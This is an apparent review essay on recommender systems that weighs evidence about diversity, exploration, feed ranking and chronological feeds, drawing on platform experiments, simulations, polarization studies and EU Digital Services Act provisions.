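### Why a pure optimizer may choose variety

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the conflict designers often describe between accuracy and diversity comes partly from how people measure accuracy. Standard measures add up the value of every item on a list, even though someone choosing a film for the evening will watch only one.

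In their main example, a user wants romance on 70 percent of evenings and action on the other 30. A film of the wrong kind is worth nothing that evening. Films of the right kind vary in value, following an exponential distribution, and the system can't tell in advance which ones will be good. If the average value of a suitable film is 1, a list of ten films is worth:

| List | If the user watches only the best film | If the user watches all ten |
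|---|---|---|
| 10 romance | 2.05 | 7.0 |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 2.37 | 5.8 |
| 5 romance, 5 action | 2.28 | 5.0 |

For someone who watches one film, the mixed list in the second row is the best possible, worth 15 percent more than a list of only romance films. An eighth romance film adds little on a romance evening because the user already has seven to choose from, but a third action film helps noticeably on an action evening. An optimizer that maximizes only the value of the user's final choice would therefore pick the mixed list, even with no added reward for variety.

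The best amount of variety depends on how the films' values are distributed. With exponential values and a long list, the best split between genres matches the user's tastes, at 70 and 30 percent. If values are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, extra films of one genre soon stop helping, and the best split moves to about 60 and 40 percent. If a few films are far better than the rest, it helps to keep searching within the favourite genre, so its best share rises above 70 percent.

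When items of one type seldom satisfy even the people who want that type, the best long list of recommendations gives that type more places, because the user needs more tries to find a good one. Peng and colleagues compare this to grocery stores, which give ice cream far more space than milk even though customers are more likely to buy milk.

The model assumes that each user wants exactly one type at a time, and most of its results concern very long lists. It also fits a shelf of films better than a continuous video feed, where viewers watch much of what they are shown. However, Peng and colleagues prove that when values are evenly spread, the best mix stays nearly the same even if people consume a sizeable fraction of the list.

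### Gains that take weeks to appear

Short experiments can miss the benefits of diversity, as Pinterest's tests show. When He and colleagues removed the diversity component from its home feed, users saved more posts on the first day, but by the second week they were saving fewer than before and their sessions were shorter. In a separate test, removing the determinantal point process reduced time spent by more than 2 percent after the first week. He and colleagues add that when a feed is narrow, the system collects less varied data from it, which leads the system to narrow the feed further.

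They don't give the size of the changes in saves, the number of users or the margins of error, so the pattern is more informative than any estimate of its size. But a company that stopped the test after a day would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and a recommender with a one-day horizon would make the same error. A short horizon may remove a feed's incentive to change people's tastes, as in the two-day example of cooking and arguments, but it also removes the incentive to avoid boring them.

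Wang and colleagues' live test on YouTube had similar results. Diversifying recommendations by intent raised the number of daily users by 0.05 percent and a measure of enjoyment by 0.09 percent. Viewers also watched a wider range of topics, and this effect grew during the experiment. The enjoyment measure combines time spent, survey answers and checks on content quality, but the company withheld its exact definition and the test's duration. The percentage gains are tiny, though YouTube has billions of users.

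The researchers also varied the strength of diversification, γ, from 0.005 to 0.04. As γ increased, the recommendations covered a wider variety of topics and became less relevant on average, but the number of daily users peaked at a γ of about 0.02. If the platform's goal is daily users, increasing γ up to that point is better optimization. Diversification limits optimization only above that point, where YouTube would give up daily users for more variety.

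A rise in long-run engagement is therefore poor evidence that a platform is optimizing less, since the platform may have found a more effective way to pursue the same proxy. That can be good for users, because people often come back to things they value. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, the feed that maximizes long-run engagement gives its user almost no benefit from each visit. Variety makes the problem worse if it keeps people returning to a feed they would rather use less.

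Pinterest also uses its re-ranking stage for something closer to a deliberate limit on optimization. Since mid-2025, it has penalized posts of doubtful quality that would appear soon after other such posts. Each earlier doubtful post within a set window adds 1/d to the penalty, where d is how many places back it is, so doubtful posts one and two places back add 1.5 in total. The stated aim is to restrict the distribution of these posts without removing them all. If they attract attention, Pinterest may be giving up some engagement, but He and colleagues don't report how much.

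### What exploration teaches a system

Exploration has an immediate downside and a later benefit, and an ordinary experiment measures only their combined effect. Mahajan and colleagues separated the two by dividing Facebook Watch users into four groups for four weeks. In two groups, exploratory videos made up about 6 percent of what the system showed, and the other two groups saw none. In each pair, one group got recommendations from a model trained partly on exploration data, and the other from a model trained without it. Both models had the same amount of training data.

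| Compared with neither | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Data from exploration only | +0.28% | No clear change |
| Both | No clear change | +3.50% |

Exploratory videos reduced engagement because they replaced videos that the system had rated with higher confidence. The data from exploratory videos offset some of that loss by improving the system's other recommendations. With both effects, engagement did not detectably fall, and users formed more strong connections with creators, including creators who were new to them. A strong connection means that a user engaged with the same creator several times within a set period.

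Mahajan and colleagues chose these connections as a measure because they tend to precede higher engagement. They wanted to escape what they call a local maximum, where a system keeps serving interests it has already identified and never finds better ones. Such exploration may broaden what people see, but its data also help the system predict what will hold their attention, which makes later optimization more effective.

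Su and colleagues studied a benefit of exploration that ordinary tests don't measure. When an exploring system discovers a good video, users in the comparison group can soon see it too, because both groups draw on the same catalogue. The researchers therefore split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5 percent of users might get recommendations from one 5 percent of the videos, while an equal group gets them from a different 5 percent. One group's system reserved slots for new and little-watched videos, and the other group's did not.

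To test whether videos could succeed without help, the researchers ended a video's special treatment once it had received a set number of positive responses, and counted only the responses that came afterward. In the exploring group, 58.5 percent more videos received over 1,000 positive responses within a week. After three months, 48 percent more had passed 10,000 and 54 percent more had passed 10 million, so exploration had found future hits as well as videos for small audiences.

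Su and colleagues then tested whether a larger supply of successful videos matters to users by hiding a random part of the catalogue from each person for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, with larger drops when more was hidden, and the loss grew over time. They inferred satisfaction from a model that predicts survey answers. They acknowledge that the relationship might not hold outside the range they tested, so adding good videos might bring little benefit even though losing the same number can do harm.

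A third test ran the uncertainty-driven ranking for six weeks, with 0.3 percent of the platform's traffic in each group. Positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6 percent, depending on the videos' age, and users responded positively to 1.25 percent more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. This is direct evidence that the benefits of exploration can outweigh its losses within weeks, at least on a platform where people like new material.

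### Variety for one listener and across many

Optimizing for engagement can narrow the range of what each person consumes while increasing the differences between what different people consume. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found this in a two-week experiment on Spotify with 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. Each subscriber saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, a neural network chose podcasts based on each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

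Personalization raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.90 percent. The researchers measured each listener's variety by entropy,

−Σ s · ln(s),

where s is the share of listening in each category. Entropy is 0 for someone who plays only comedy, 0.69 for someone who divides their listening equally between comedy and news, and 1.39 with four equal categories. Among people who played any podcasts, average entropy was 11.51 percent lower with personalization. The differences between listeners, meanwhile, grew by 5.96 percent.

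Personalization also led more people to try podcasts, so the two groups of listeners behind the entropy figure weren't strictly comparable. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either case and found a similar fall in entropy, of 11.29 percent. Those people also played slightly fewer podcasts with personalization, so the overall rise in plays came entirely from new listeners. All the effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended.

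Both shelves existed only to increase listening, so the study tests more precise optimization, not injected diversity. Two weeks may also be too short to reveal whether narrower listening drives people away. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier observational research in which Spotify users with varied habits were less likely to leave, though loyal users may simply have more time to develop varied habits. The results may also not carry over to other settings. Holtz and colleagues mention a different field experiment in which a recommender maintained or slightly increased individual variety but reduced variety across the population.

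### Do people like the added variety?

In one of the earliest large tests, Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) re-ranked book recommendations to cover more of each reader's interests. They analysed 361,349 ratings and ran an online study with more than 2,100 people. *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* reports that the varied lists were less accurate on average but readers were more satisfied with them, particularly when the original list came from a common method that recommends books similar to those a reader already likes. The benefit had a limit, because readers could perceive only a certain amount of added variety.

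A more recent experiment suggests that the benefit depends on the person. In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) first interviewed 17 active users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender. Twelve of the 16 who discussed the range of its recommendations felt that it had been too narrow at some point. But of the ten who gave an opinion about this, six were neutral, saying that narrow or broad recommendations could be useful depending on the occasion.

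The researchers then ran a six-week experiment with 1,859 users, divided by how varied their past ratings were. One group saw no change. Another got an extra row of broad recommendations, with one film from each of 24 clusters on each of the first three pages. A third got a similar row with a slider for setting the amount of variety.

With the slider, people with narrow past tastes logged in 8.3 times a month, compared with 5.7 in the unchanged group, and they still logged in more often during the three months after the experiment. People whose tastes were already varied added fewer films to their watchlist with the slider, 0.69 per visit compared with 1.03 in the unchanged group. After the experiment, those in this varied-taste group who had seen the broad row without a slider also added fewer films than the unchanged group.

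These differences are small compared with the variation among users, and Sun and colleagues made many comparisons, so some may be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, because someone whose recommendations are already varied has less to gain from more variety and may have to pass over more unsuitable films.

Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, try to locate the point at which novelty stops helping each person. If U is usefulness to the user and E is the amount of exploration, that point comes when

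the change in average U per unit of E ≤ 0.

One study ran four standard recommenders on old records from 6,040 MovieLens users and 1,000 users of the music service Last.fm. It sorted the resulting lists by variety and checked how often each list contained the item the user actually chose next. Beyond a modest level, more variety often did not improve predictions, and sometimes made them worse. Users with short histories reached this limit sooner, which would be a reason to give newcomers less novelty than long-standing users.

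But the evidence for such a rule is weak. The users never saw these lists, and nobody deliberately varied the amount of novelty. The measure also gives no credit for an unfamiliar song that someone would have loved but never came across, so it favours familiar choices. The finding about short histories may partly reflect the method, which places a user's limit at the first step that brings no improvement. With only a few records, such a step can easily happen by chance.

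### What a diversity requirement costs

Requiring more variety than an engagement optimizer would choose limits optimization, and *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media* (Baumann, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much this can reduce engagement. In its model of Twitter, users see posts that others share and posts that the platform inserts into their feeds. There are T types of post, and the platform can insert one post per user at each step. Every user must see an average of at least δ posts of each type per step, counting posts shared by others.

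If the platform simply set aside part of each feed for every type, it would lose at most (T − 1)δ of its maximum engagement. With four types and δ = 0.05, that is 15 percent. The loss is smaller when people have broad interests. Suppose that no user shares any type of post with a probability above β, and that each user's average probability across the types is at least α. Baumann and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most

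Tδ · (1 − α/β).

If α is half of β, the limit in the same example falls to 10 percent. The bound holds for any network of followers.

They then applied the model to two sets of Twitter data from 2016, using shares as the measure of engagement. One covered a week of posts about abortion by 7,284 users, and the other a week of posts about gun control by 3,975 users:

| Engagement given up | Minimum per type, abortion | Minimum per type, gun control |
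|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 0.03 | About 0.025 |
| 10% | About 0.07 | About 0.04 |

An equal division would give each of the four types in the abortion data 0.25 posts per step. Giving up 5 percent of engagement therefore guarantees each type about an eighth of that share, and giving up 10 percent guarantees over a quarter. This is a modest amount of variety, but the engagement losses are smaller than the 9 and 21 percent that the general bound permits for these data.

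These are calculations from estimated sharing habits, and no platform changed its feed to test them. In the model, those habits stay fixed, so nobody gets bored with a narrow feed or leaves because of an unfamiliar one. If real users behave like Pinterest's, part of the predicted loss might disappear after a few weeks, and a small amount of required variety might even increase engagement.

The requirement also restricts only the mix of types. Within each type, the platform can still choose the posts that will be shared most, so a feed made up of the angriest post from each side could satisfy the rule. To limit this, designers would have to weaken the ranking within types or change the ranking criteria.

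## Does injected diversity weaken a recommender's influence on its users?

A feed that gives up some engagement for variety may still influence its users as much as before. Its influence would appear weaker if their preferences drifted less, their attitudes depended less on what the system favours, or they acted more often on goals they endorse. Clicks and scores for a list's variety don't measure these changes.

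Researchers sometimes infer a recommender's effect on people from the mix of items it recommends. In an example from *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), a new method recommended more neutral political articles to a user and fewer highly emotional ones, and the paper concludes that this reduces polarization. But a list of articles can't show whether a reader's opinions changed. Higley, Burke and colleagues, who built a news service for running tests on live readers, write in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) that such tests are comparatively rare in this field.

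Even a measured change in attitudes doesn't necessarily show that diversity weakens a recommender's influence, because a feed that makes people friendlier to their political opponents has still influenced them. For a clearer test, researchers could use the recommender to push some users in an arbitrary direction, vary the diversity of their feeds, and check whether the push has less effect in the more diverse ones.

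### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a platform that added one kind of video its usual ranking would mostly have left out. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video service with over 400 million daily users promoted clips of 28 celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. It randomly assigned a tenth of its users to the campaign. When they used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system ranked each reminder by

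usual score + b,

where b is a fixed bonus whose size the platform did not reveal. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and it ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others. Reminders reached 18.5 percent of the campaign group and 2.3 percent of the comparison group.

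| Outcome | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% |
| Total use | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear effect |
| Live-stream viewing | No clear effect | No clear effect |

These averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. If the whole effect came from people who received a reminder because of the campaign, their late-night use rose by 93 percent and their total use by 13.5 percent. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected.

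Luo and colleagues propose this explanation:

1. The recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos, so it showed them few.
2. Because they saw few, their behaviour gave the system little reason to correct its estimate.
3. The bonus put a celebrity clip in their feeds, and they responded to it.
4. Their responses became training data.
5. The updated recommender showed them more of what they would watch, and it continued to do so after the bonus ended.

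The feeds did change in the eight weeks after the campaign. Games took up a 3.9 percent larger share of recommendations in the campaign group than in the comparison group, and anime a 2.5 percent larger share. The share for books fell by 2.4 percent and the share for current affairs by 1.3 percent. Categories that celebrity fans had already tended to see gained the most. Users also played a larger proportion of the videos they were offered in almost every category, which suggests better matching. Luo and colleagues argue that novelty or the celebrities' persuasiveness would have produced a briefer and narrower effect. Viewing of live streams, which a different system handles, did not rise. This also counts against a general increase in enthusiasm for the app.

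The evidence for retraining is indirect. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later might have seen a different mix even if its estimate of their tastes had not changed. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

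The campaign promoted one popular kind of content, so its results can't predict the effect of a more varied feed. But they reveal a risk that also applies to injected diversity. A recommender that still maximizes engagement can use responses to any added item to hold users' attention better. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could run such campaigns to discover hidden demand, though they acknowledge the conflict with users' well-being. They didn't measure well-being, so some of the extra viewing may have been worthwhile, but the campaign still increased the late-night use it was meant to reduce.

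### Keeping the responses out of training

If the proposed mechanism is right, a platform could prevent the lasting effect by excluding responses to injected items from its training data. Luo and colleagues did not test this. The closest evidence is Mahajan and colleagues' experiment on Facebook Watch, where exploration data raised engagement even among people who saw no exploratory videos. Leaving those data out would have prevented that gain, but the experiment did not measure whether it would also have reduced the system's influence on users.

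Excluding these responses would not undo the injected item's immediate effect, and it would be hard to exclude them all. Someone who sees a singer's sleep reminder may search for the singer the next day, and the logs would record that search as ordinary behaviour. Excluding every response would also prevent the system from learning that a user dislikes the injected items. A platform could instead use the responses only to choose future injected items, and keep them out of the model that predicts engagement.

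### Simulated feedback loops

Simulations can follow a recommender's retraining for longer than most experiments can. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) began with the Amazon purchases of about 2,200 people. Each simulated shopper chose from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise they chose from a pool of 40 percent generally popular products, 40 percent products they often bought and 20 percent products new to them. The recommender periodically retrained on these choices.

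Individual shoppers bought a wider variety of products, while total demand became concentrated on fewer of them. This is known as the diversity paradox. It can happen when people all branch out from their habits towards the same popular items.

The same researchers revised this account in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which added music listening and ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months. At the end, individual consumption was generally more varied at higher adoption rates, especially for music, but at any given rate it became less varied over time. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

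That conclusion goes further than the results. Variety fell at every adoption rate, including zero, when nobody followed a recommendation. The decline must therefore come at least partly from the assumed shopping habits, which favour items that are already popular. The measure is also misleading because it uses the Gini coefficient, which is zero when someone consumes each of their items equally often. A listener who plays only two artists, in equal amounts, counts as more varied than one who plays twenty but has a favourite.

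The evidence that recommendations concentrate demand is stronger, at least for shopping. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for total Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. With three of the recommenders, the overlap between people's purchases more than doubled. Neither study injected diversity, and both tracked only what people consumed, so they can't show whether added variety would protect users' goals.

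### When random variety drives people away

Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model users whose tastes change. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but people who reject its recommendations may find some elsewhere. Thus

chance of harm = (1 − chance of accepting a recommendation) · harmful share of the user's own choices.

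Someone who accepts 80 percent of recommendations, and who chooses harmfully a quarter of the time when choosing for themselves, makes a harmful choice 5 percent of the time.

If tastes are fixed, recommending the most appealing items both maximizes clicks and minimizes harm. Chee and colleagues prove that this remains the best policy however heavily designers penalize harm. The result no longer holds if each choice draws a person's tastes towards the chosen item. An item that appeals now may then make harmful items more appealing later, so designers have to account for how their recommendations change tastes.

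Chee and colleagues adjust the recommendations gradually, calculating at each step how a small change would affect the user's long-run tastes. A natural alternative is to find the best recommendations for the user's current tastes, work out how they would change those tastes, and repeat. They prove that this alternative can give results arbitrarily far from the best, because each round treats tastes as fixed and so ignores the penalty.

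They tested the policies on simulated users based on real film ratings, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. Films with the most severe parental rating in any category counted as harmful:

| Policy | Accepted, action films | Harmful choices, action films | Accepted, science fiction | Harmful choices, science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for changing tastes | 81.0% | 5.5% | 81.2% | 3.7% |
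| Ranks by original tastes | 77.8% | 7.1% | 74.9% | 5.4% |
| Recommends at random | 48.7% | 16.2% | 38.5% | 12.9% |

Random recommendations led to the most harm in all five genres, mainly because users rejected them more often. For action films, roughly 32 percent of users' own choices were harmful with random recommendations, compared with 29 percent with the best policy. The policies therefore differed far more in how often users rejected recommendations than in how often users' own choices were harmful.

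This is a warning against variety that ignores what people want, but it depends on the platform's own catalogue being harmless. If a feed contains manipulative videos, variety that drives people away could reduce the harm.

### Balanced recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, came closest to testing an arbitrary push. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans in total. In three of them, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each later video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Balanced recommendations offered two videos from each side of the issue, while slanted ones offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that didn't.

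Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. On average, they raised the liberal share of choices by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. Effects on attitudes were mostly too small to detect. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where attitudes shifted by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video. In a fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos, and sequences that became more extreme had no clear effect compared with those that didn't.

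The researchers also randomly assigned moderates a liberal or conservative opening video, so its slant did not depend on their own views. With slanted recommendations, moderates who began with a conservative video later chose fewer liberal videos and ended with slightly more conservative views than those who began with a liberal one. The researchers detected neither difference with balanced recommendations.

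Much of the difference in viewing follows from the design. Someone choosing at random from slanted recommendations would pick liberal videos about 38 percent of the time after a conservative opening and 62 percent after a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the figure would be 50 percent in both cases. The result for attitudes suggests that balance may weaken the effect of an arbitrary start. But this is only weak evidence of protection, because an effect that is detectable in one group and not in another may still be similar in both.

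Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, and the recommendations didn't draw on their viewing histories. The experiments therefore can't rule out influence that builds up over months or affects a small, vulnerable group. Over this short period, even slanted recommendations had little effect on attitudes, so there was little influence for balanced ones to prevent. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer study by Haroon and colleagues, in which nudges led more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes.

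### Diverse news in real feeds

The largest recent field test lasted six months, around the 2024 US presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. For one group, the extension added news posts on topics that interested them, drawn from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings. News made up at most 15 percent of the resulting feed.

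The added news reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by 0.044 standard deviations, about enough to move the average person from the 50th percentile of hostility to the 48th. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their knowledge of the news did not measurably improve. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may have upset people or that posts from unfamiliar sources may have displaced ones they valued.

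This is an effect on people, not just on a list, but diversity may not have caused it. The outlets were credible as well as varied, and the trial did not separate the two. For another group, the trial replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and the change in hostility was not statistically significant. Lower hostility also doesn't mean that the feed influenced people less. The added posts didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news, so it's unclear whether they worked by informing people's judgement.

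Exposure to opposing views can also backfire. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) cites a field experiment by Bail and colleagues in which Republicans became substantially more conservative after a month of seeing opposing views, while Democrats showed no significant change. The paper's model may explain these results. In it, added diversity reduces polarization when people move towards the views they encounter and increases it when those views repel them. The paper says the mixed results of field experiments are consistent with this mechanism but don't establish it. If the mechanism is right, designers would have to know how a particular group reacts to opposing views before they could predict whether variety would help.

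### Ranking hostile posts lower

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that changed the ranking of particular posts instead of adding variety. It ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users of X. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

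| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts ranked lower | −91.2% | +2.11 |
| Hostile posts added | +23.1% | −2.48 |

The margins of error are wide. For the first group, the true effect on warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Neither change to the feed had a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes.

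Changing the ranking for a week was therefore enough to alter how people felt about their opponents. Across the study, 74 percent of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a feed can influence attitudes without its users realizing it. Influence that users don't notice is hard to resist, but this doesn't establish that the feed exploited a weakness.

In Stray and colleagues' trial, ranking constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as adding news did. Piccardi and colleagues' results might suggest that removing harmful content works better than adding variety, but this trial doesn't support that. Both methods selected posts for particular qualities, and those qualities may matter more than variety itself.

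### Measuring manipulation directly

None of these experiments measured manipulation under injected diversity. They recorded viewing, attitudes or feelings, and any of these can change because someone learned something or because the feed exploited a weakness. The experiments also didn't measure whether people endorsed the changes or had become better at acting on their own goals.

Researchers could test whether variety weakens a recommender's influence by repeating Rahman and colleagues' experiment with arbitrary stock rankings and giving half of the participants recommendations from several independent sources. If tailoring the AI's arguments to each person made less difference among them, variety would have weakened a form of influence that at least partly bypasses judgement. Testing a feed would require a longer study, with follow-up interviews months later and separate results for the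 people most easily influenced.

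## What happens when users get an unoptimized feed or set the limit themselves?

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without predicting which ones will hold their attention. It removes the recommender's ranking, whereas injected diversity leaves most of it in place. A chronological feed is therefore the extreme case of limited optimization, like a quantilizer that copies its base distribution. Researchers have tested such feeds on thousands of users, and European law now requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling.

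### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues (2023) tested chronological feeds around the 2020 US presidential election, in a joint project of Meta and outside academics. The researchers recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds, then randomly assigned them to keep their usual feed or get a chronological one for three months (Iyer 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

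The volunteers were heavy users. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, those with the usual feed spent 73 percent more time each day than the average active US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. Removing the ranking therefore cut their time on the platform by about 21 percent. Iyer reports that people with chronological feeds also spent 36 percent more time on TikTok and 20 percent more on YouTube, so a platform that stops optimizing may send its users to competitors that still optimize.

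The chronological feed also changed what people saw:

| Content | Average share, Facebook | Change, Facebook | Average share, Instagram | Change, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, people saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics and slightly fewer from sources on the other side. They instead saw more from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences.

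Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Three months may have been too short. The participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm had already selected much of what they shared.

The increase in untrustworthy content may have done little harm on average. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports an experiment that cut such content by about 70 percent during the same election and had no measurable effect on many outcomes. But the paper also reports that a small share of users saw most of this content, and an average can easily miss an effect on them.

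### What Twitter's ranking added

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that the platform's engagement ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The participants then rated every tweet without being told which set it came from. As *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports, the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones in these ways:

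| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The ranking was therefore slightly better than time order at finding tweets people wanted, but worse at finding political tweets they wanted. Removing the ranking everywhere would avoid this larger problem with politics, but users would lose a small benefit on other subjects.

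Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while those attacking the other side stayed about as common. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

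A later study suggests why engagement is a poor guide to what people want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to each person. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from the accounts they followed, on a scale from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). The correlation with the values that the algorithm amplified was −0.15.

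People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Their replies fitted less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply in order to argue, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts to argue with. The algorithm can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. They haven't tested this explanation experimentally. If it's right, giving replies less weight would address the cause directly, whereas a general limit on optimization would only weaken it. The mismatch also wasn't universal, since in a repeat of the study the amplified values agreed very slightly with Republicans' own.

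### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment could only take the algorithm away from people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of turning it on for people who had been using the chronological feed. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either chronological or algorithmic. Before the experiment, 76 percent used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one.

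| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No clear change | No clear change |

Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off did not move people's views back. That test had about three times as many participants, so a small sample doesn't explain the different result.

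The accounts people followed may explain this. People who got the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. Among the minority who shared their feed data, time on the algorithmic feed raised the number of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed by 60 percent. Gauthier and colleagues think the same process could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, because participants in that earlier study already followed accounts that the algorithm had helped them find.

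Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from those who kept the default, for example in how much they want control, and so react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but differences in personality could still explain it. Some posts may also have persuaded people with information, so the shift in views doesn't prove manipulation.

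### What a chronological feed still selects

A platform that orders posts by time no longer selects for engagement, but it favours whoever posts most often. If someone follows forty friends who each post once a day and one news outlet that posts sixty times a day, the outlet supplies 60 percent of the feed, however little the person cares about it. Publishers can exploit this as easily as they exploit a ranking, by posting more.

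Removing a feed's ranking also removes any protections built into it. In the simplified Facebook formula that Brown reproduces, posts that are likely to be clickbait lose points, and a chronological feed has no such penalty. This may partly explain why Facebook users saw more from untrustworthy sources when their feeds were chronological, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

Earlier optimization also affects the list of followed accounts, as the experiment on X shows. Milli and colleagues point out that this complicates their comparison, because the ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what authors had learned to write. A chronological feed is a useful reference for measuring what a ranking adds, but designers shouldn't assume that its base level of harm is low.

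### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some say over ranking. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 27 Recommender system transparency*, requires online platforms to state in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use and any options users have for changing them. Article 38, set out in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, requires only the largest platforms and search engines to offer, for each of their recommenders, at least one option not based on profiling (roughly, using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour).

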